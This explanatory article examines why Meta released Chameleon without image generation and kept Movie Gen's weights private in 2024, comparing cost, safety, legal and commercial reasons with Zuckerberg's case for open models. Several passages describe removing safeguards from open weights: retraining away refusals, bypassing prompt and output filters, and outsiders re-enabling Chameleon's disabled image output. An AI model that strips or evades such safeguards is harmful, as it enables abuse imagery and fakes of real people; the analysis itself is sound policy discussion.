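# Meta's 2024 decisions to keep Movie Gen unreleased and to release Chameleon without image generation

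## What did Meta build, and which parts did it release?

In 2024 Meta presented Chameleon, a generative AI system that handles text and still images, and Movie Gen, which generates video and sound. On 18 June its research division, FAIR (Fundamental AI Research), released a version of Chameleon for researchers to download. This version produces only text, although the model Meta had described a month earlier could also produce images. Meta announced Movie Gen on 4 October but did not release it. Meta cited safety as its reason for withholding Chameleon's image generation. For Movie Gen, it mainly cited cost and speed, and mentioned risk only in general terms.

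### Weights, licences and products

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers adjusted during training until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A "7B" model has about seven billion of them. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers, examine its internals, or train it further to do things its developer never planned.

An open-weight release makes a model's weights available for download, under whatever licence. The term "open source" normally implies permissive terms and the full code as well, though people often use it for open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts, classes Meta's Llama language models as open-weight only, because Meta attaches restrictive conditions to them and publishes the code for running them but not the code for training them. A research-only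 licence is more restrictive, letting people download and study a model but forbidding commercial use. With product access, people use a model through a company's app or website, and the company keeps the weights.

The main practical difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights is that a company can't take published weights back. If Meta finds a fault in a model that runs on its own servers, it can repair the model for everyone at once or switch it off. If the weights are published, hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but anyone who saved the files still has them. Safeguards are also easier to remove from a model that the user can retrain.

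### Chameleon: one network for words and pictures

A language model works on tokens, small units of text from a fixed vocabulary, and writes by predicting one token after another. Chameleon extends this to images. A converter turns each image into a sequence of tokens from the same vocabulary as the tokens for text and computer code, so the network receives a photograph and a question about it as a single sequence. Each token the network predicts may be a piece of a word or a piece of an image, and a run of image tokens is converted back into an image.

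The more common approach in 2024 was "late fusion", in which developers train separate models for text and images and then join them. VentureBeat's *Meta introduces Chameleon, a state-of-the-art multimodal model* explained that this works well but limits a system's ability to combine text and images or produce documents that alternate between them. The model most similar to Chameleon was Google's Gemini, which also took in text and images as tokens but used a separate decoder to generate images.

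Meta trained Chameleon in two sizes, with 7 billion and 34 billion parameters (weights), using more than five million hours of processor time. VentureBeat reported 4.4 trillion tokens of training data, while The Decoder, an AI news site, reported 10 trillion for the larger model; both figures could be right if the model went through the data about twice. On Meta's tests, the larger model outperformed comparable models at captioning images and answering questions about them. It roughly matched Mixtral 8x7B and Gemini Pro, two well-known language models of the time, on commonsense reasoning and reading comprehension. Human raters also preferred its mixed answers of text and pictures to those of Gemini Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4V. Meta left the ability to produce pictures out of the June release.

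### What came out in June 2024

On 18 June, Meta (2024) announced the release of "key components" of its 7B and 34B Chameleon models. Both had undergone safety tuning, which is extra training to make a model decline harmful requests. They accepted any mixture of text and images but produced only text. Meta added that it was "not releasing the Chameleon image generation model" at that time.

The released weights seem to have been a version of the full model with image generation blocked, although that phrase suggests that Meta withheld a separate model. The same network takes in and produces image tokens, and the licence refers to functionality that Meta had "disabled". The announcement did not explain how Meta had blocked it.

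Readers could easily miss the restriction. The announcement on Meta's corporate site, *Releasing New AI Research Models to Accelerate Innovation at Scale*, had a heading about Chameleon's ability to generate both text and images but didn't mention that the public version could generate only text. The Decoder reported the release in similar terms. Tom's Guide did report the limit, in *Meta just dropped an open source GPT-4o style model*.

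Meta (2024) required users to share their contact details and accept the licence before downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models; those who applied to Meta directly received a link by email. The project's description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *chameleon*, lists code for running the models, a browser tool for viewing their inputs and outputs, and the prompts Meta used for human evaluation. The larger model is labelled 30B on both pages but 34B in the announcement.

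### The licence and the use policy

Meta's *Chameleon Research License* (2024) allows users to run, copy, modify and redistribute the models for noncommercial research, which Meta defined as work not primarily intended for commercial advantage or payment. The limit also covers outputs, so a company could not sell captions that Chameleon wrote. Anyone who redistributes the models, modified or not, must do so under the same agreement and include a copy of it. Researchers who publish results must acknowledge the licence.

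The licence incorporates a separate use policy that prohibits using the models for, among much else, child exploitation, harassment, malware, weapons development, disinformation, impersonation and pornography. Users also may not pass off Chameleon's outputs as human work.

Both documents prohibit users from getting around Meta's safety measures or enabling "functionality disabled by Meta". Image generation is the obvious example, since the full version of Chameleon could generate images and the released version outputs only text. The restriction is only contractual, so if a user breaks it, Meta may end the agreement, and the user must then delete the files. But Meta has little means of checking whether they have, and a user who ignores the terms still has working weights.

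### Movie Gen: video, sound and editing

Less than four months later, Meta announced Movie Gen, a group of models. The largest, Movie Gen Video, has 30 billion parameters and makes clips of up to 16 seconds from a written description. Movie Gen Audio has 13 billion parameters and adds sound effects and instrumental music, but not speech. One further version of the video model makes personalised clips, and another edits existing footage.

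The video model works differently from Chameleon. It starts with random noise the size of the whole clip and, over about fifty steps, shifts all of it towards a plausible video. The training method, flow matching, teaches the network to predict the direction of each shift. According to the Meta team's technical paper, *Movie Gen* (2024), a separate network first compresses video eightfold in height, width and time. A 16-second clip at 16 frames a second has 256 frames of 768 by 768 pixels. Compression leaves 32 frames of 96 by 96, which the model cuts into two-by-two blocks, or tokens, so it handles 32 × 48 × 48 = 73,728 tokens at a time. Another component then enlarges the result to full high definition. The training data was on the order of a hundred million videos and a billion images, which Meta (2024) described as a mix of licensed and publicly available data.

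For a personalised video, the user supplies one photograph of a person and a description of what that person should be doing. When the team trained this version on photographs taken from the target clips, it tended to copy the pose and expression, so they added training pairs in which the photograph came from outside the clip. In a test with 50 people who were not in the training data, raters judged the best frame really or somewhat similar to the person in about 66 per cent of cases, compared with under 4 per cent for ID-Animator, an earlier research system.

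Movie Gen edits both generated clips and real footage by following written instructions. Reuters' *Meta, challenging OpenAI, announces new AI model that can generate video* (2024) describes examples in which Meta put pom-poms in the hands of a man running through a desert and added a puddle across the dry car park under a skateboarder. Raters preferred Movie Gen's edits to the previous best system's more than 74 per cent of the time.

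### How it compared with its rivals

Meta also had human raters compare Movie Gen Video with Runway's Gen3, Luma Labs' model, OpenAI's Sora and the Chinese model Kling 1.5. Raters saw two clips side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. Three raters judged most questions and six judged those on realism and beauty, with the majority deciding the result. The net win rate, which runs from −100 to 100, is the percentage of comparisons Movie Gen won minus the percentage it lost. A score of 8 could mean 54 wins and 46 losses in 100 comparisons, or 34 wins, 26 losses and 40 ties.

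| Movie Gen's net win rate (%) | Runway Gen3 | Luma | Sora | Kling 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | 35.02 | 60.58 | 8.23 | 3.87 |
| Consistency between frames | 33.1 | 42.14 | 8.22 | 13.5 |
| Natural motion | 19.27 | 29.33 | 4.43 | 0.52 |
| Amount of motion | −1.72 | 23.59 | 8.86 | −10.04 |
| Match to the prompt | 10.45 | 12.23 | 17.72 | −1.99 |
| Realism | 48.49 | 61.83 | 11.62 | 37.09 |
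| Aesthetics | 38.55 | 48.19 | 6.45 | 26.88 |

Movie Gen had large leads over Runway and Luma. Its lead over Sora on overall quality was modest, since the paper gives a standard deviation of about five points and counts a win as significant only above two standard deviations. Kling 1.5 matched Movie Gen overall and produced more movement, some of it distorted.

The evidence for the Sora column is also weaker than for the others. OpenAI had not released Sora to the public, so the team could use only the clips that OpenAI had chosen to show. To compensate, the team generated five Movie Gen clips for each prompt and picked one by hand. For the other three competitors, it used unselected clips on both sides where it could. All of these scores come from Meta's own tests against the versions that competitors had in 2024.

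The clips also had faults. During a demonstration for The New York Times, a request for a dog talking on a mobile phone produced a phone with a human hand attached (*Meta unveils instant AI video generator with sounds*, New York Times article republished in Oman Observer, 2024). The paper lists problems with complex shapes, object handling, physics, and keeping sound in sync with fast movement such as tap dancing.

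### What the public received

Meta did not release the Movie Gen model, but it published a paper that covers the architecture, data preparation and training in detail. The paper is 90 pages long, according to Axios' *Meta unveils advanced video-creation AI* (2024). Meta also released two benchmarks that others can use to test their own systems. Meta's *Dataset Card for the Movie Gen Benchmark* describes the video benchmark, which contains 1,003 prompts and the unselected clips that Movie Gen produced for them, under a noncommercial licence. The audio benchmark has 527 generated videos with prompts for sound effects and music, according to Analytics Drift's *Meta Announces Open-sourcing of Movie Gen Bench* (2024), which dates the announcement of both benchmarks to 18 October.

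An outside group could use this material to rate Movie Gen's clips against another model's and check part of Meta's comparison, but it could not try its own prompts, look for ways to misuse the system or build on it. Few groups could have rebuilt Movie Gen from the paper, since the training for personalised video alone ran on 4,096 processors.

Meta gave a few chosen film-makers and other professionals access to the working Movie Gen model. Its spokespeople told Reuters that Meta was unlikely to release the model openly to developers, as it had with Llama, and that Movie Gen would come to Meta's own products in 2025. The table lists what Meta had made public for each model by the end of October 2024.

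| | Chameleon | Movie Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | Yes, in May 2024 | Yes, about 90 pages |
| Weights | 7B and 34B, text-only output, research-only licence | None |
| Code | For running the models and viewing results | None for running the models |
| Benchmarks | Evaluation prompts | Two, for video and for audio |
| Sample outputs | No separate set | Unselected clips for all 1,003 video prompts, and the audio set |
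| Product access | None announced | Selected professionals only; Meta's own products planned for 2025 |

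## What reasons did Meta give, and how well do they hold up?

Meta explained the missing image generation in three sentences of its June announcement. It wrote that it had taken steps to develop Chameleon responsibly but that "risks remain". It hoped the released models would encourage researchers to design new detection and mitigation methods.

Meta's announcement gave safety as the reason but didn't identify the danger. People can use image generators to make sexual images of children, fake photographs of real people or false evidence for a political claim. Meta's use policy for Chameleon prohibits all of these, but it also covers text, so it doesn't show which of them led Meta to block image generation. The announcement also contained no test results, such as how often the full model produced prohibited images or how easily a user could undo its safety tuning. Meta didn't estimate how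 much Chameleon would add to what people could already do with downloadable image generators.

In the same announcement, Meta presented JASCO, a model that generates music from text, chords and beats, and planned to publish its weights later that month. Meta was therefore willing to release some media-generating models, so its concern was presumably with images in particular. It also released AudioSeal, which puts a watermark (a hidden signal) into AI-generated speech so that a detector can find the generated parts of a longer recording, and it mentioned a similar approach for images. Watermarks give less protection once a model's weights are public. If a separate program adds the mark after the model makes the image, anyone running the model can skip that program. This would have been a reasonable argument for withholding image generation, but Meta didn't make it.

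The hope that outsiders would work on detection is harder to reconcile with what Meta released. Building a detector for Chameleon's pictures requires many of those pictures, and the released version produces none. Researchers can still test how it responds to harmful images, or to a harmful request divided between a picture and a caption, and they can examine the weights. The release was therefore more useful for studying mitigation than detection. Meta said it was withholding image generation "at this time", which suggested that it might release it later, but it gave no date or conditions.

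Armen Aghajanyan, who worked on Chameleon, wrote on X in May, a month before the release, that the models "were done training 5 months ago" and that the team had progressed significantly since, Tom's Guide reports. The models were therefore about six months old when Meta released them. Meta may already have had something better, in which case the withheld image generation had less commercial value than it seemed to. But Aghajanyan's post was about technical progress and is not evidence about the risk.

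The safety reason for Chameleon is plausible, then, but Meta gave outsiders nothing with which to test it.

### What Meta's executives said about Movie Gen

Meta gave more reasons for Movie Gen than for Chameleon, and most were about product readiness. In its 4 October announcement, Meta wrote of moving "toward a potential future release" and acknowledged that it could still improve the models' speed and quality. It did not cite risk there as a reason to wait.

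Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, was blunter that week on Threads, Meta's social network. He wrote that Meta would not be ready to release Movie Gen as a product "anytime soon" because "it's still expensive and generation time is too long", as quoted in PetaPixel's *Meta Shows Off its 'Industry-Leading' AI Video Generator Called Movie Gen*. TechSpot contrasted this with an Instagram post in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that Instagram users could have Movie Gen in 2025.

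Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's vice president of generative AI, sounded closer to Zuckerberg. Axios's 4 October report quoted him as saying, "We're very much on the productization path." He gave no launch date but ruled out a consumer product that year. Engadget's *Meta's Movie Gen looks like a huge leap forward for AI video* described the system as "purely research at the moment". These accounts differ more in tone than in content. Meta had a research system that it hoped to turn into a product in 2025, if it could make the system fast and cheap enough.

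Connor Hayes, another vice president for generative AI, said in Meta's *Partnering with Blumhouse, creators, and the entertainment industry* (17 October 2024) that Meta did not plan to put Movie Gen into public products until 2025. He wanted to talk early with creative workers about making the tool useful and ensuring "its responsible use". Blumhouse, a company best known for horror films, had chosen several film-makers to try it, including Aneesh Chaganty and Casey Affleck. The feedback Meta described was about finding ideas, exploring mood and making sound effects. Meta did not report that any participants had tried to misuse the system, so the pilot is better evidence of product development than of safety testing.

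These statements all concern when the public could use Movie Gen through Meta. Meta made only one statement that directly addressed whether developers could have the model itself. On 4 October, its spokespeople told Reuters that an open release was unlikely and that the company considers the risks of each model individually, but they declined to comment on its assessment of Movie Gen. Meta therefore gave specific reasons for delaying the product but only a general reference to risk for withholding the weights.

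### Was Movie Gen really too expensive?

Cox gave no figures, but *Movie Gen* describes the model's design in enough detail for a rough estimate. To turn noise into a 16-second clip, the 30-billion-parameter network has to process all 73,728 of the clip's tokens at every step.

In each pass, the network mainly does two things. It applies its weights to every token, which takes about two arithmetic operations per weight. It also compares every token with every other token, a process called attention, so that each part of the clip can influence the rest. The work attention takes grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling a clip's length quadruples that work. Movie Gen's network has 48 layers and represents each token with 6,144 numbers. At this clip length, attention takes more work than applying the weights.

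The team had already cut the number of steps from 250 to 50, with very similar results. It found that the earliest steps largely determine the scene and its motion, and that later ones change much less. The model therefore takes the first 25 steps as usual and covers the remaining 225 in 25 increasingly large jumps. The team also used a technique called guidance to keep clips close to the prompt. Guidance normally requires two passes at each step, one with the prompt and one without it.

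| Part of the estimate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the clip | 32 × 48 × 48 | 73,728 |
| Applying the weights, per pass | 2 × 30 billion × 73,728 | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ operations |
| Attention, per pass | 4 × 73,728² × 6,144 × 48 | 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations |
| Whole clip | 50 steps × 2 passes × 10.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations |
| Time on one processor | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) | About 45 minutes |

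The last row assumes an Nvidia H100, the processor Meta used to train the model, running at about 40 per cent of its peak speed. The true figure could easily be half or double this. The estimate also leaves out rewriting the user's prompt, enlarging the picture to full high definition and adding sound.

Eight processors sharing the work evenly would take just under six minutes. This is consistent with a New York Times report, reproduced in CUNY Academic Commons' *Meta Unveils Instant A.I. Video Generator (Meta Movie Gen)!* (2024), that Meta's demonstration clips were "created in minutes".

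A chatbot costs far less to run than Movie Gen. A language model of the same size writing a 1,000-token answer processes each token about once. Movie Gen processes 73,728 tokens 50 times, or about 3.7 million in all, and guidance doubles that work. Language models use processors less efficiently because they write one token at a time, so the gap in cost is smaller than the gap in arithmetic, but it is still very large.

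If Instagram users made ten million clips a day, a modest number for an app of that size, and each clip took 45 minutes of processor time, Meta would need 7.5 million processor-hours a day, or about 312,000 H100s running around the clock. It used at most 6,144 to train the model. Cox's reason holds up well for a free product, and users who have to wait several minutes for a 16-second clip may not come back.

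Meta also had reason to expect the cost to fall. The team had already replaced the 70-billion-parameter language model that rewrote users' prompts with an 8-billion-parameter one, to reduce waiting time. It noted that distillation, which trains a model to reach a similar result in fewer steps, could also speed up video generation but would need further training. Both suggest that Meta was delaying the release while engineers made the system cheaper.

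None of this is a reason to withhold the weights. Meta pays for every clip when it hosts a model, but anyone who downloads the model pays for their own processors and puts up with the wait. At two bytes per weight, the video model takes up about 60 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Long clips need extra room for intermediate results, so most hobbyists could not have run the full model at home, but a university laboratory or a small company with a few H100s probably could have. Meta's own costs would have been mostly one-off, such as preparing the code and having lawyers review the licence. Outside engineers might also have made the model faster, which would have helped with the problem Cox described.

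In fairness to Cox, he was writing about a product and did not offer cost as a reason for keeping the weights private.

### How much did risk matter?

*Movie Gen* ends with a short passage on safety, which is the other possible source for Meta's thinking about risk. The team wrote that it had developed the models for research and that the models needed several improvements before deployment. They could learn unintended associations, for example between words and images, and could pick up biases from the training videos or the language of prompts. The team had also studied only English prompts.

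These limitations are real, but they are weak reasons to withhold the model. Outsiders with the weights could have measured the biases and tried prompts in other languages. In the passage, Meta mentions misuse only in general terms and does not discuss fake videos of real people, although one version of Movie Gen can make a video of a person from a single photograph.

The team did promise that when Meta deployed the models, it would add separate safety models to reject prompts or finished clips that broke its policies. If a user asked for a video of a politician taking a bribe, the prompt filter could block the request before the video model started work. If the user disguised the request to get past that filter, the clip filter could still block the video before the user saw it.

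This works only while Meta controls the computers that run the model. Someone who has the weights can run the video model without either filter and can undo any training that makes it refuse requests. If Meta was relying on filters, it had a sound reason to offer Movie Gen through its apps and keep the weights private. This is the best safety argument for the decision, but it is an inference from the paper, which does not state it. Meta's spokespeople declined to give Reuters this argument.

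### The election, the training data and competition

Meta's explanations don't rule out other motives, such as concern about the US presidential election, which was 32 days away when Meta announced Movie Gen. Reuters noted in its report that lawmakers were worried about AI-generated fakes in elections in the United States, Pakistan, India and Indonesia. The New York Times report carried by CUNY Academic Commons mentioned experts' fears of cheap online disinformation. Neither reported that the election had influenced Meta.

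The timing makes it reasonable to suspect that the election played a part, but it is the only evidence. A convincing fake released in October could have done harm before anyone corrected it, and Meta could not have recalled the weights. But the election would explain a delay of only a few weeks, and the spokespeople called an open release unlikely without linking that to any date. Holding the product back until 2025 would have avoided the election, but cost could also explain the wait.

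There is more evidence of Meta's caution about its training data. Axios and PetaPixel both found its reference to licensed and publicly available data vague. Material can be publicly available without its owners having agreed to let a company train on it. Engadget pointed out that Meta had admitted training AI models on data from Australian users' accounts, and that its data sources outside its own products were even less clear. The technical paper explains at length how the team filtered its videos, but describes the original collection only by the videos' length and general subjects. At least 60 per cent of the clips in the high-resolution training set contained people, so the source of the videos matters for privacy as well as copyright.

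Publishing the weights could have added to Meta's legal exposure. Film studios or photographers could have run unlimited prompts to look for clips that closely resembled their own work, with no filter and no record of the search on Meta's servers. PetaPixel recalled that the video company Runway had faced revelations in July about taking YouTube videos for training. But Meta was planning a public product, which would also have let copyright owners search for copies, though less freely. The evidence shows that Meta was reticent about its data, but not that legal risk was why it kept the weights.

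Commercial advantage has the strongest circumstantial support. Al-Dahle told Axios that Movie Gen was "the most advanced video generation system that we know of", and Meta intended to put it into its own apps. In the October announcement, Meta imagined people using it to animate a "day in the life" video for Reels, Instagram's short-video feature, or to send a birthday greeting on WhatsApp. Rivals were also seeking business from the film industry. Reuters reported that OpenAI had been meeting Hollywood executives about Sora, and that the studio Lionsgate had agreed to let Runway train a model on its film and television library. If Meta had published the weights under permissive terms, a competitor could have built a similar service without paying to train the model.

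This explanation has two weaknesses. Meta still gave its rivals a lot of information by publishing a long account of how it built and trained Movie Gen. It could also have released the weights under a research-only licence, as it had with Chameleon. Meta's commercial plans for Movie Gen are publicly documented, but no one at the company said they were the reason for withholding the weights.

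## Were the decisions consistent with Meta's case for open models?

On 23 July 2024, five weeks after releasing Chameleon and ten weeks before announcing Movie Gen, Meta published its fullest argument for giving models away, Zuckerberg's letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The letter accompanied Llama 3.1, whose biggest version was the largest language model Meta had released. Zuckerberg called such releases "open source", though "open-weight" is more exact. He wrote about Llama and did not promise to publish every model Meta built, but he made his safety argument in general terms. If that argument holds for text, Meta needed a reason why it would not hold for pictures.

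### The case Zuckerberg made

Much of the letter makes a commercial case for open models. Zuckerberg wrote that developers want to train models on their own data, keep that data off other companies' servers, and avoid depending on a supplier who can change the terms. Meta also worried about depending on a competitor, after years of building phone apps under Apple's rules. He argued that open release cost Meta little because selling access to models was not its business.

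On safety, he separated accidents from deliberate misuse. He argued that openness helps prevent accidents because people find more of a model's faults when more of them can inspect it. Time quotes his claim that open-source software has historically been more secure "for this reason". He argued that governments and large companies would counter misuse by running more powerful AI than criminals could and using it to stop them. He also proposed judging harm by whether a model helps people do more than they could with information they can already find online.

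Hamza Tariq Chaudhry, a policy specialist at the AI-risk nonprofit Future of Life Institute, objected in Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected the most authoritarian states to repurpose models like Llama to hold on to power. This is a serious objection to the balance-of-strength argument, but it applies to Llama at least as much as to Movie Gen, so it does not explain why Meta released Llama but not Movie Gen.

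### What he had declined to promise

In *Mark Zuckerberg*, an April 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Zuckerberg said he was very much in favour of open source but had not "committed to releasing every single thing that we do". He said he would hold a model back if its capabilities changed qualitatively and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked what kind of change would give him doubts, Zuckerberg said this was hard to answer in the abstract, but that whether Meta could mitigate a model's bad behaviour mattered more than what the behaviour was. This is close to the model-by-model policy that Meta's spokespeople described in October.

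Patel then pointed out that anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try, and called it an issue. But he argued that AI concentrated in one institution could be just as dangerous as AI that everyone has. Later he said that the harms needing most attention were ordinary ones, such as fraud, in which "someone takes a model and does something to hurt a person". Making a fake sexual picture of a real person is a harm of this kind.

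Zuckerberg also had a commercial reservation. Meta publishes infrastructure, such as its server designs, but keeps the code for Instagram private. "We don't tend to open source our product", he told Patel. He said that opening a model would be a harder economic decision if it became "more of the product itself", because Meta would be turning its own product into a commodity. Llama was a component that Meta could build many things on, whereas Movie Gen, which turns a user's description into a clip, was much nearer to a finished feature. Zuckerberg had therefore given a reason to keep such a model private six months before Meta announced Movie Gen, although no one at Meta later cited it.

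In the same interview, he announced that Meta's assistant would now generate images while the user was still typing, and could animate them. Meta was adding image generation to its own apps two months before it released Chameleon without that ability. The company evidently did not consider image generation too dangerous for the public to use, so any general objection it had was to releasing the weights.

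### Earlier image, video and audio models

Both decisions also followed Meta's practice since 2022. In September of that year, it announced Make-A-Video, which made short silent clips from written descriptions. Meta published a paper but no weights, and wrote that it wanted to keep testing so that each step of a release would be safe. In June 2023, it withheld the model and code for Voicebox, which could imitate a voice from a two-second recording, citing the risk of misuse.

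CM3Leon, which Meta announced a month after Voicebox, is the closest precedent for Chameleon. Like Chameleon, it was a single network that handled text and images as tokens and could produce both. Meta described CM3Leon in a paper but did not release the weights, and it gave no explicit reason.

Music was the main exception. In June 2023, Meta published the code and weights of MusicGen, which composes short pieces from a description, and restricted the weights to noncommercial use. It did the same with JASCO, the music model it presented alongside Chameleon. Meta also published translation models that produce speech, but it mostly released music models and withheld those that clone voices or generate pictures and video. A company trying to protect identifiable people would make roughly the same choices, but so might one that wanted image and video features for its own apps, so the precedents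 do not establish Meta's motive.

### Does scrutiny make an image generator safer?

A critic can easily use the letter to argue against Meta's decisions. Publishing a full image model would let outsiders find its faults and build detectors for its images. Meta said it wanted this kind of work when it released Chameleon.

The best reply is that scrutiny helps when users want the fault fixed. A bank running Llama will install a fix when someone finds a security hole, but a teenager making fake nudes of a classmate doesn't want a fix and can keep using the old version. Zuckerberg's other mechanism, stronger AI in the hands of large institutions, can catch some of these pictures on big platforms. It can't detect what someone does on a private computer, and the classmate may already have been hurt by the time a platform removes a picture.

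Experience with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone has been able to download since 2022, supports this reply. For an October 2023 report, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet, counted 20,254 AI-generated images posted to one dark-web forum in a month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal and judged that 2,978 broke UK law, most of them realistic enough for the law to treat as photographs. Offenders could download everything they needed, retrain a model on pictures of a particular child, and work offline, where no company could refuse a prompt. The count covers a single forum and doesn't measure how much of this material people would have made without open models, but it shows that the removal of safeguards is a practical problem.

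David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group on online abuse, found evidence in December 2023 that supports both sides. He searched LAION-5B, a public index of billions of web images that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion, and identified more than 3,000 entries that he suspected were child abuse images. Outside organisations confirmed about a thousand of them, and LAION took the dataset offline. Thiel could do this because the dataset was public, so scrutiny worked as Zuckerberg said it should. But he could only recommend that sites stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 that lacked safety measures "where feasible", because thousands of people already had copies.

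Defenders of open release can reasonably answer that anyone who wanted to abuse an image generator in June 2024 could already use Stable Diffusion. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for measuring marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what existing technology already allows. Zuckerberg's own test is very similar.

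That test is awkward for Meta because it gives a stronger safety case for withholding Movie Gen, where Meta talked mostly about cost and speed, than for withholding Chameleon's image generation, where it cited safety. Chameleon's images would have added much risk only if they were better than those of existing generators or easier to misuse, and Meta published no such comparison. Movie Gen probably would have added more risk, since Meta considered it the most advanced video system it knew of and one version could put real people into clips.

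Neither decision contradicts what Zuckerberg had said, since he had reserved the right to withhold models and had named harm to individuals as a priority. But his letter is weaker because he presented openness as the safer course without mentioning that Meta had just made an exception on safety grounds.

### Which risks Meta wrote down

Patel had told Zuckerberg that he wished Meta would say in advance which findings would stop a release, and Zuckerberg called this a fair point about existential risk. Meta did this in its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025 (Meta, 2025). The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, noted in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that the company had promised such a document at an international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The group welcomed Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release, calling it a "refreshing concession" from a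 company that had campaigned so hard for openness.

The framework covers catastrophes that people might cause through cyberattacks or through chemical and biological weapons. A harm has to pass four tests to come within it:

- it is plausible, so that Meta can trace and simulate a path to it
- it is catastrophic, with large-scale and devastating effects
- it is "net new", so that nobody could bring it about with existing tools
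- its effects are immediate or beyond remedy

Fake sexual images are plausible, and a victim can rarely get every copy removed. But they usually harm people one at a time, and existing tools already produce them, so they fail the second and third tests. The framework would not have stopped Meta from publishing Movie Gen or Chameleon's image generation. Meta noted that it assesses other risks elsewhere in its governance programme, but the framework sets no threshold for them. In the accompanying post, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), Meta called open-sourcing AI "not optional" and essential to American leadership.

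Meta later replaced this document with Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which is labelled version 2.

| | Version 1.1 (February 2025) | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of human control over AI |
| What counts as "net new" | Harm that existing tools can't produce | Harm that existing tools can't produce without general-purpose AI |
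| Future open releases | Meta intends to continue them | Meta sees benefits in sharing weights but doesn't state that intention |
| Image and video misuse | Not a covered risk | Not a covered risk in itself; impersonation appears under large-scale scams |

The second version also addresses Patel's point. When Meta tests a model whose weights it may publish, it has to consider opponents who can retrain it, whereas for a hosted model it considers opponents who can only send requests. The same reasoning would justify offering Movie Gen through an app without publishing its weights. Meta has written that reasoning into its rules for weapons and cyberattacks, but not for fake videos of real people.

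### Muse Spark, closed and then opened

In July 2025 Zuckerberg published a second letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, about AI that would surpass human abilities. He wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*, treated this as a shift that might lead to fewer open releases. But Zuckerberg had told Patel much the same in April 2024, though he had added then that he was optimistic Meta could keep opening its models for the foreseeable future.

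Meta's practice changed in April 2026, when it released Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Muse Spark was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a division Meta had set up the previous year. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called the model a clean break from Llama. According to Quartz (2026), Meta hoped to open later versions.

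In 2024, Meta was willing to release Chameleon once its output was limited to text. In 2026 it closed Muse Spark, although *Life After Llama* records that this model took in text, images and speech but produced only text. Worry about fake pictures therefore can't have been the reason for closing Muse Spark, and the Chameleon decision wasn't a first step towards that closure.

Money is a better explanation. The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* described a company that had come to prefer models it could keep proprietary and charge for. The July 2024 letter had argued that open release cost Meta little because it did not sell access, and that argument no longer holds for such a company. Movie Gen looks more like a forerunner of this change, since Meta wanted the model for its own products. But the commercial motive for withholding Movie Gen is an inference,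 and Meta went on publishing Llama weights into 2025. There is no evidence that the company had already decided to close its language models in October 2024, and it would be surprising if it had.

The closed period was also short. On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model for personal computers, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. Zuckerberg published a long essay with it, and *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) quotes him warning against AI controlled by a select few, a concern he had also raised with Patel. Fortune (2026) stressed his wish to compete with Chinese open models, while Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* pointed to business customers who wanted control of their models. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he also said that an independent board would approve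 the safety criteria for releases and review whether Meta met them.

In October Meta published the weights of a much larger model, with 816 billion parameters. Meta explained in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that it had given the model extra safety training because open weights carry their own risks. The licence has limited commercial terms, though many developers can use the model for free. Chen (2026) summed up the policy in her headline, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*.

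The open model is version 1.2, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), but Meta's developer site lists a later version, 1.3. The October release did not include Muse Image, Meta's image generator.

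## What happened to the two models, and did holding them back matter?

Meta appears never to have released Chameleon's image generation or Movie Gen's weights. In 2025 it released a simpler video editor "inspired by" Movie Gen. In 2026 it launched a new image model and previewed a new video model, again without publishing the weights. By then other developers had published models with most of the capabilities Meta had held back.

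### Chameleon

In June 2024 Meta said it was not releasing the image generator "at this time". Nine months later, Meta's Hugging Face page for the 7B model still listed the same two sizes under the same research licence and mentioned no version that produced images. The page still said "more details and usage examples coming soon", which suggests that the team had moved on. Hugging Face still counted 26,948 downloads of the 7B version in a month, though that figure can include automated and repeat downloads.

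There is no sign of a later release. In June 2025, Meta summarised the history of its image and video work, from Make-A-Scene in 2022 to its Llama Image models and then Movie Gen, without mentioning Chameleon. It also did not mention Chameleon when it launched its new image model in July 2026.

Within weeks of Chameleon's release in June 2024, outside researchers published a version that produces images as well as text, described in *ANOLE* (2024). Once a model's weights are public, then, restrictions on its output depend largely on the licence and on users' restraint. Meta is not known to have taken legal action to enforce the licence.

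The restriction still had some effect, since anyone who ran Meta's own files as supplied got only text. That probably deterred casual users, but it was least likely to stop people determined to misuse the model, who are the ones a safety restriction most needs to stop. Meta could have prevented such misuse by keeping all the weights private, as it had with CM3Leon, but then researchers would have had no model to study.

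It is hard to say whether restoring Chameleon's image generation did any harm. No well-known cases of abuse involve it, but that may only be because people who wanted to make abusive pictures already had better tools.

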